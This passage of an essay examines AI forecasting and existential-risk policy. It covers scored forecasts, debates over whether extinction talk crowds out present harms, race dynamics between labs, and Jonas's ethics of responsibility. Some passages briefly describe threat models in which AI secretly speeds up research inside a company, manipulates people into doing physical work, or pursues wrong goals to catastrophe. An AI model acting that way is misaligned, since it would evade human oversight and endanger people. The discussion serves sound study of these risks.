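Scores published in 2026 show that forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. The best-known fast forecast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. At that rate, events it expected at the end of 2027 would happen in about mid-2029. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), a separate count, lists 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the rest as emerging or not yet testable.

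Another forecaster erred in the opposite direction. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the Planned Obsolescence blogger explains that a mid-January forecast of AI's 2026 time horizon on software tasks already looked too low by early March. The blogger's 2025 forecasts, scored in an earlier post, were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI revenue. The annual State of AI Report's team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for the year ahead, though a hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were.

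Most of these forecasters graded themselves, and they probably pay more attention to AI than almost anyone. Even so, a scenario that is too fast by a factor of one and a half has a much smaller error than the fifty-year gaps in Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

### Why extinction is harder to forecast than arrival

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids strike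 from physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to trust a forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be good enough.

They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never reports less than 1%. The second would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better.

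This exaggerates the difficulty, because the two forecasters are answering different questions. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, and a large tournament could ask that many. But a good score would show only that someone judges ordinary rare events well, not that they understand what a superhuman machine would do, so the lack of anything to compare with AI extinction remains a serious problem.

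Narayanan and Kapoor think a person who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again, and that such forecasts can guide lower-stakes policies. They object that governments would be restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to those who lose by it. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before a ban, but it barely weakens the case for forecasting AI's arrival. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high, since the forecasts are no better at ruling out a high risk than a negligible one.

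Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus at the time, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting numbers on risks helps people find where they disagree, even about unprecedented events. In her example, a sceptic thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe to one in a thousand.

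These numbers are inconsistent. The possibility of the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman does not point this out, but it helps her case, because a sceptic who had said only that catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" would not have discovered the mistake.

Some people would rather give a range than a single number, and philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone's range for an AI catastrophe by 2056 runs from 0.08% to 24%, the low and high estimates from the surveys. If a defence is worth buying above a probability of one in a million, it is worth buying at every probability in the range. If the threshold is 2%, it is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others, and the person needs another rule. One cautious rule is to pick the option whose worst expected result is least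 bad. If the defence costs 10 and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 500, doing nothing has an expected loss of up to 0.24 × 500, or 120, so this rule favours the defence. Other rules permit either choice. A forecast can help this person by narrowing the range until it lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

### Four ways to estimate a date

Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, divide the main methods of forecasting AGI into four classes.

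| Method | How it works | A recent result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Ask researchers for dates or probabilities | 50% by 2047 | Wording changes the answers by decades |
| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | Combine many people's estimates and reward accuracy | About 2033 | Questions need a narrow definition of AGI, which makes the dates earlier |
| Models of computing power | Estimate how much computing AGI needs and when developers will have it | About 2033 or 2040, depending on the model | Small changes in the assumptions move the date by decades |
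| Trend extrapolation | Extend measured trends in computing or performance | Week-long software projects by the late 2020s, or sooner | Cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau |

The most influential forecast based on computing power is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level system by comparing it with the human brain's computing power, the total computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and that of all of evolution. She then projected when developers could obtain that much. In 2020 her median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 because computing and algorithms had improved faster than she assumed. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence.

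People also mean different things by the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely used, and when it affects the whole of society. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In wargames held in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

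The first stage matters most for the argument about existential risk, because a system might be dangerous before its developer sells it to anyone. A forecast based on economic statistics could miss that system.

Sarma and colleagues call AI forecasting an immature field. No forecast of AGI has yet come true or proved false in a way that could show who forecasts it well. Small teams build the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. The tests that track progress also become less useful as AI models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later, close to the 90% expected of human experts. By then it was hard to tell good models apart by their scores. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option on that test 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data.

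The researchers rate the evidence by how consistent and independent it is. The rating is high for trends in computing, the amount of investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, medium for whether larger models will keep improving at the same rate, and low for specific dates. The shift may deserve a lower rating, since forecasters read each other's work and the companies that invest most also tend to predict the earliest dates. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and although the researchers checked every citation, the review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts, which Grace had corrected ten years earlier.

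### Do poor forecasts cancel the duty?

An unreliable forecast can still be useful if it improves a decision. In the earlier example, the threat has a 1% chance of being real, the defence costs 10, and the loss is 500. If the only forecaster misses half of real threats and raises false alarms in a fifth of safe cases, an alarm raises the probability from 1% to about 2.5%. That is above the 2% threshold for preparing, so the forecast is still worth 0.47. It becomes worthless once alarms are only about twice as likely when the threat is real as when it is not.

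The better forecaster in the same example was worth 3.42, so bringing the worse one up to that standard would be worth 2.95. Poor reliability lowers the value of a forecast today, but it also leaves more to gain from improving the method.

This reply works only if the method can improve, but the exact year of AGI may be as hard to predict as an individual earthquake. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they predict badly. Nobody knows how many insights AGI still needs, if any. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem, even though such problems are defined more precisely than AGI is.

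Forecasts of near-term AI progress have more room to improve because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest run by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which people predicted scores on AI benchmarks. In the first year, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated the scores. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often things happened, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. One contest is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the older research on feedback.

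Sarma and colleagues propose fairly ordinary improvements. Independent teams would rebuild the leading forecasting models and look for assumptions that make them fail. Forecasters would compete on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and their scores would help determine how much weight to give their longer-range estimates. Evaluators outside the AI companies would keep replacing tests that are no longer useful and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Most of this will come too late if advanced AI is only a few years away.

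### Which forecasts are worth making?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accept near-term forecasting but think planning around distant forecasts is impractical, because the unknowns grow exponentially. They expect several "checkpoints" on any path to extinction. For example, an AI that killed everyone would soon fail unless machines already ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that keep computers working. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could see it happening and intervene.

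Their checkpoints are useful, but somebody has to monitor them. Their claim that AI cannot be dangerous until the economy is automated is also the kind of distant forecast they distrust. It assumes that no AI would act recklessly and that none could get people to do the physical work, although they do suggest training people to recognise manipulation. Sarma and colleagues describe how AI could instead speed up AI research inside a company before outsiders notice much change. Monitoring mines and power stations would give no early warning of this, so observers would also need to know how much of the research AI was doing.

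The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies starts from the same uncertainty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that humanity should act now because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and people may not find out until it is too late. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. The example is a good answer to anyone who wants a date before acting. But Szilard's letter was itself a forecast of what physicists might be able to build, and it was worth sending without a date.

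Sarma and colleagues would have governments use AI forecasts in a similar way. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be terrible and hard to handle. Forecasters can help by describing several possible paths for AI and the events that would show which path the world is on. Different events matter for different policies. Security agencies should respond when a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability, but help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, as long as the programmes already exist.

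They want these events to make officials reconsider their plans, but they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. The right threshold is hard to choose years ahead, and people will argue about what it means when AI crosses it. But officials can easily ignore a trigger for reconsidering. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response. Officials could reduce this danger by promising in advance that, when a particular event occurs, they will explain publicly what they will do or why they will do nothing.

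The evidence best supports forecasts of specific, measurable events in the next year or two, especially forecasts that start from the existing trend and combine many people's judgements. Hickman gives an example from outside AI. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

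The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues want, such as how a treaty would change the expected date, could be even more useful but are harder to check. If no government signs the treaty, nobody can score the forecast of what would have followed. Forecasters can partly get around this by choosing conditions likely to be settled soon, such as whether AI can complete a several-week software project by the end of next year, and by saying beforehand how each answer would change their longer-range estimates.

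A government cannot use any of these short-range forecasts to decide when to begin a defence that takes twenty years to build, so it has only the rough long-range estimates to rely on.

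## Can forecasting do harm or crowd out better work?

Critics of work on AI catastrophe worry that talk of a distant disaster draws journalists, regulators and researchers away from harm that AI is doing now. This concerns them more than the cost of the work, which is small for a team like Chalmers's. Some forecasts might also bring the disaster closer.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

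In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one imagined future takes attention away from other futures and from present problems, such as the power of a few large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned computing, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also suspect that companies selling AI warn that it could escape human control because such warnings attract attention.

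The medical ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint in *AI and the falling sky*. They retell a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit land on its head, decides the earth is ending, and starts a stampede, and they see the same "calamity thinking" in warnings about AI. They object that people who profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate about its ethics, and that concern for the far future can become an excuse for neglecting people who are badly off today. They still want people to consider existential risk from AI, but together with other existential risks, AI's possible benefits and its present harms.

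Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool cannot grow, worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. The public cares a great deal about Siberian tigers and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça think superintelligence is charismatic like the tiger, thanks largely to the *Terminator* films, while climate change lacks charisma, like the mole-rat.

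Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that rises because of new evidence from worry that rises for other reasons, such as a gripping film. They think ChatGPT did provide some evidence, but they suspect that films explain part of the increase. Judging whether people now worry too much would require an estimate of how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. They do not attempt this estimate, which is the one forecasters try to make.

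None of these writers measured whether attention had moved. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in their argument. For example, critics say that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk brought in money, it might not have come from work on present harms.

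### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

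Everyone then rated AI's dangers. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
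| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and which did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

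This is good evidence against a simple version of the finite pool, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or lost jobs. It is little evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants read five headlines once, and by 2024 even the control group had probably seen many others. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another. But a foundation that spends $10 million on one problem cannot spend it on another, and a parliament has a limited number of days for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

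Government actions in 2023 don't clearly show whether publicity about extinction crowds out work on other AI harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of such publicity, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the UK's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the publicity.

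Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups that want to mobilise the public. If they are right, warnings of extinction both crowd out other concerns less than critics fear and achieve less than supporters hope.

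The loss also depends on what the forecasters would otherwise be doing. If ninety of Chalmers's hundred researchers would have gone into finance or AI companies, and ten would have studied biased algorithms, hiring them all takes ten people away from the study of bias. Some of the team's work would also help the study of bias, because an outsider with enough access to test a model for dangerous abilities can often test it for bias too. Chalmers's answer to McDermott and Dennett, that a topic can matter even if another matters more, still justifies a team of this size, but not a publicity campaign.

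### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a version of this complaint in *If and Then* (2007), which is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that many arguments begin with something that might happen and end with something we must do at once. For example, if doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That is true, but some people drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in murder. Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce, and people should not waste it on futures they have no reason to believe in.

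Nordmann criticizes Bostrom's argument that because nobody can be sure human-level AI will not exist by 2050, it is important to consider the possibility that it will. Nordmann is right that this is a bad inference, since it would work equally well for almost any fantasy. But AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave human-level AI, on a demanding definition, an even chance of arriving by 2047. A future that seemed incredible to a careful critic in 2007 became the standard forecast within two decades, so a rule against thinking about incredible futures would have left people much less time to prepare.

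The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientists without moral guidance and have to abandon some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it concerns the present. A cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough. This reasoning is another form of the fifth premise of the six-step argument, and it is open to the same Pascal's mugging objection.

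Nordmann's position allows for forecasting. He complained that Bostrom asked people to consider consequences "instead of seeking better information". He also approved of how the public had approached global warming, first making sure the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it. Forecasters work on the "if", so his objection applies much more strongly to a philosopher who drafts a legal code for superintelligent machines than to one who asks when, or whether, such machines will exist.

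Preparing for the wrong date can still be useful. King, Whitaker and Jones describe in *Speculative Ethics* how the geneticist Francis Collins predicted in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on patients' genetic tests. By 2010 this was happening far less than he had imagined. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers and insurers may use genetic information, and that work helped people write sensible guidelines and laws.

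### False alarms, false precision and self-fulfilling forecasts

Speculation about nanotechnology had worse results. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that copy themselves until they have turned the world into "grey goo". He later accepted that manufacturing at that scale does not need self-replicating machines, so a ban on them would remove the danger. By then the story had dominated public ideas of nanotechnology for years, and Drexler said the fear was interfering with research. King and colleagues think it probably also distracted ethicists from more ordinary questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

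Damage of this kind should count against the value of a forecast. In the earlier example of a 1% threat, the forecaster raised a false alarm in 9.9% of cases, and the forecast was still worth 3.42. That figure accounted for the 10 wasted on preparing after each false alarm, but not for needless fear or lost trust. If this extra damage came to more than about 35 per false alarm, it would be better to have no forecaster. Correct warnings can also reduce trust, because when people prepare in time and nothing terrible happens, the warning looks like a false alarm.

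Bareis and colleagues report that the papers they reviewed are full of calculated probabilities and dates, and argue that these give guesswork an "aura" of objectivity. A writer who supplies a figure starts to look like an expert, and readers can take a claim that some measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage as an instruction to adopt it. Quoting the middle estimate for 2056, 3%, without adding that other surveys imply anything from 0.08% to 24%, encourages readers to mistake a guess for an objective finding. Leaving out the numbers is not a good solution, because, as Hickman argued, they help people find where they disagree.

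A forecast may also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Nordmann points out that the computer industry then used it as a roadmap, so it came true partly because companies had planned around it. A predicted date for advanced AI could have the same effect, because investors could use it to estimate when they would see a return.

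Suppose that advanced AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and that a widely believed forecast attracts enough money to raise this to 5%. The chance that it arrives within ten years, before anyone can finish a defence that takes ten years to build, rises from 26% to 40%. The forecast then does harm unless it also leads people to start the defence sooner or build a better one. In practice, one more forecast from a university would probably change much less, because the heads of AI companies already announce early dates.

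### How a perfect forecast can hurt everyone who reads it

Under Good's theorem, free evidence never makes a lone decision-maker's prospects worse on average. The theorem does not cover competitors who read the same evidence.

Suppose two companies want to build advanced AI, and each can work carefully or rush. Advanced AI is either near, in which case a company that rushes could have it soon, or far off, in which case rushing wastes money. The companies think the two possibilities are equally likely. The table shows what a company gets, in invented units.

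| Its choice | AI is near and its rival is careful | AI is near and its rival rushes | AI is far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rush | 14 | 4 | 0 |

Without a forecast, both companies are careful. If its rival is careful, a company gets 10 by being careful and an average of 7 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it averages 5 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Being careful is better either way, so each company gets 10.

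Now someone publishes a free and perfectly accurate forecast. If it shows that AI is far off, nothing changes. If it shows that AI is near, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets 4. On average each company now gets (4 + 10) ÷ 2, or 7, which is 3 less than without the forecast. People outside the companies may lose far more if rushed systems are dangerous.

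A company whose rival was bound to be careful would gain from the same forecast. It would rush only when AI was near and would average 12 instead of 10. This also makes it hard for the companies to agree to do without forecasts. If only one has the forecast, it averages 12 and its rival 5. If both have it, each averages 7. So each company gains 2 by getting the forecast, whether or not its rival has it, although both would be better off if neither had it.

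Information about competitors can also be dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can work out how many precautions it can take and still win, which is very few when its lead is small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A public ranking of AI companies could therefore make the company in last place more reckless.

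These results depend on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing raises risks that the racer also faces. Suppose a company in the example that rushes alone gets 9 instead of 14, because its own system might destroy it. Two companies that trust each other will then stay careful even when they know that AI is near, since each gets 10 by staying careful and would get only 9 by rushing. If they don't trust each other, they may still both rush. Forecasts of how dangerous a rushed system would be could therefore undo some of the harm done by forecasts of when it will arrive.

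Secrecy has dangers too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies companies that have agreed to slow down but can hide their newest systems for a while. The longer it takes a rival to see the progress, the more attractive cheating becomes. The original payoffs illustrate this if AI is near, the companies choose again every three months, and the race has an even chance of ending after each round. A company that keeps the agreement then expects 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20. If it cheats and its rival notices after one round and starts rushing too, it expects 14 + 4, or 18, which is less than it would get by keeping the agreement. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the company expects 14 + 7 + 2, or 23, so it does better by cheating.

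So what forecasters publish matters. Evidence that a company is breaking an agreement to slow down can help others enforce the agreement, but if there is no agreement, announcing that powerful AI is within reach can start a race. Forecasters could show some results to governments before publishing them, although keeping a warning secret for long gives everyone else less time to prepare.

### A climb to Armageddon

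Forecasts are supposed to prompt safety work, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that this work could make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from her current height will break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

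The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a serious failure at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

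It follows that we should not do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle, but they think it is surprisingly hard to refute. The argument does not apply to most safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not make it grow more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without safety work an AI system soon fails and kills 20,000 people, after which everyone stops building such systems. With safety work, any failure would come years later and kill two million. The safety work is worth doing only if it brings the chance of that later failure below 1%.

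An optimist will reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye in darts. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and one bad moment with a very powerful system could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that it will certainly fail.

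Others would try to soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people also make mistakes when limiting damage, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down. With enough of these, a fall from higher up need not be worse.

A better reply is that we should care about all the failures, not only the first. In Cappelen and colleagues' own example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. They answer that AI may be different, because losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. That is possible, but if the town would otherwise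 be doomed, its chance of survival would have to rise by more than 6.7 percentage points to make up for 2,000 deaths. Many people would also refuse to let a village die as a lesson to others, whatever the numbers.

The argument therefore works only if early failures prevent later ones. In the invented example, they did so only because everyone stopped building AI after the first. If developers fix the fault and carry on, the early failure adds 20,000 deaths to whatever harm comes later. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas developers whose system fails keep their chips and methods and can resume at nearly the same level of capability.

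The argument still gives forecasters reason to worry. Safety work that prevents small accidents also removes evidence about how AI fails, so forecasters need companies to report near misses. A reassuring forecast could also do harm. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. But the argument gives no reason to withhold a forecast that persuades people to stop building for a while. Cappelen and colleagues include a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their conclusion.

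## What kind of duty would it be, and who would owe it?

A hundred people forecasting advanced AI would probably be worth their salaries, provided they are careful about what they publish. That alone does not oblige anyone to hire them. Giving a kidney to a stranger usually does more good than keeping it, but few people think everyone with two healthy kidneys must give one away. Anyone who concludes that we *ought* to forecast therefore needs to explain why forecasting is required as well as good, and who "we" are.

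### Must we do the most good?

Consequentialists think we always have a duty to do whatever has the best expected results. Their best-known example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that anyone passing a shallow pond must wade in to save a drowning child, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer thought that distance makes no moral difference, and that people in rich countries must therefore save distant children too.

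Many people reply that this demands too much. There is always another child to save, so a forecaster earning $200,000 a year would have to keep giving until another donation hurt them about as much as it helped anyone else.

The rule could also require people not to fund forecasting. Bednets saved lives more cheaply than the 1,000 forecasters in the earlier example, so a consequentialist donor who counted only people now alive would have to buy bednets instead.

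Singer also offered a weaker rule, that we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This is close to the argument's fifth premise, about cheap steps against immense losses. But cheap steps add up, and a thousand donations of $100 come to $100,000. Governments can afford many more such steps than individuals can. If the United States found a thousand dangers that each deserved a $20 million team, the teams would cost $20 billion a year, or about 0.3% of federal spending. The weaker rule is therefore a plausible basis for a government's duty, but individuals need some limit on how often it applies.

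### Jonas and the duty to know

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had created a duty to know what our actions will do. In *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), he observes that older moral rules concerned people who lived near each other at the same time. Following them took only ordinary good sense, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects. Technology now has effects that spread across the planet, build on each other and may be irreversible, so Jonas calls knowledge "a prime duty" and says it should match the scale of what we do.

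Jonas concedes that our power to act grows faster than our power to predict. He therefore argues that the duty to know includes recognising our ignorance, and that we should hold back where we can't foresee the results. This is about as direct a defence of a duty to forecast as there is in philosophy, and it does not depend on multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives.

Jonas developed the idea in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains its central method. People naturally fear their own violent death, but they feel little about the fate of strangers a century from now. Jonas thought we have a duty to imagine what could happen to those strangers and a second duty to let the thought frighten us. The fear is useful because we often learn what we value by seeing it threatened. For example, someone might discover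 how much she cares about elections by imagining a machine that governed well without them. The imagined future only has to reveal what is at stake, so it need not be likely.

Jonas also wanted a "comparative futurology", a science of where different technologies might lead. The duty he proposes is therefore more to describe possible futures than to predict a date.

Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity starts from the fact that every action is something of a gamble, because nobody can foresee all its effects. We can't avoid risking other people's interests to some extent, but we may not normally risk everything they have. A statesman may stake a nation's existence in a war to save it from destruction, but not to make a comfortable nation richer, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. No one may stake humanity as a whole. Humanity has no right to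 end itself, even if a person might have the right to end their own life. Jonas called this "an unqualified command" (quoted in Santa Clara University's *Lesson Eight*).

Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* contrasts the ban with "meliorism", the belief that we must improve human life no matter what. A developer who would risk extinction to cure cancer is a meliorist. The ban is less helpful against a developer who hopes that AI will prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Humanity could then die out whether or not anyone builds the AI, so somebody has to compare the risks.

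When predictions conflict, Jonas gives priority to the bad one. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) uses the example of a homeowner with two advisers to show why this can be sensible. Extra fire insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 if the house burned down. One adviser puts the chance of that at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the other at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. On the first adviser's figure alone, the insurance is worth only $50 a year. When both figures are weighted by their chance of being right, it is worth 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500, or $230 a year, so the homeowner should buy it.

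This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, however, and at $300 the homeowner should refuse. Jonas goes further when the risk is to humanity. According to *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019), he does not treat probability as decisive, and the mere possibility of the worst outcome is enough.

That exposes Jonas to the charge that his rule would forbid almost everything. Rendall borrows an example about television signals, which might attract aliens who destroy the Earth. They might also attract aliens who save it, but the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, so perhaps we should stop broadcasting. Jonas widened his rule further by protecting the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, and by counting nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats.

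Rendall would limit the rule to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, where we understand how the harm would happen. Jonas himself distinguished well-grounded possibilities from "mere fearful fantasies". AI is a harder case because there is a detailed account of how a capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, unlike for the aliens, but nobody has observed the later stages of that process. The account is enough to justify investigating, but it only weakly supports a ban with no exceptions.

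Rendall also suggests that if technology keeps producing such dangers, the problem may be the technology rather than a restrictive rule. This is a fair reply to someone who merely finds caution inconvenient, but it does not help when caution is also dangerous.

Giving bad news priority in the forecast, rather than in the decision, creates a further danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports an objection by John Harris and Søren Holm that people who systematically discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. Suppose a forecaster doubles a 3% risk to be safe, and a minister doubles the forecaster's figure for the same reason. The minister now acts on 12%, and neither knows that the other made an adjustment. Forecasters should report what they believe and let decision-makers add the caution.

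Jonas had trouble proving that there is a duty to ensure humanity continues. In 1972 he wrote that this duty could have only a metaphysical foundation, and admitted that he was stuck trying to find one. His later attempt starts from purposes in living nature, but Bertrand thinks he never quite shows that such a rational metaphysics is possible. People who already share his conclusion may not mind the lack of proof. But his claim that powerful people should find out what they are doing requires much less metaphysics.

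### Blame for not finding out

Two older examples support that claim. In 1877 the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his ship needs repairs. Repairs are expensive, so he talks himself into believing the ship is safe and sends a party of emigrants to sea. It sinks and they drown. Clifford held the owner guilty of their deaths, however sincere his belief, because he had no right to it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

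In her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith used the example of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger, but only because he has failed to read a medical journal that described it. Smith called a failure like this a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant when they later act.

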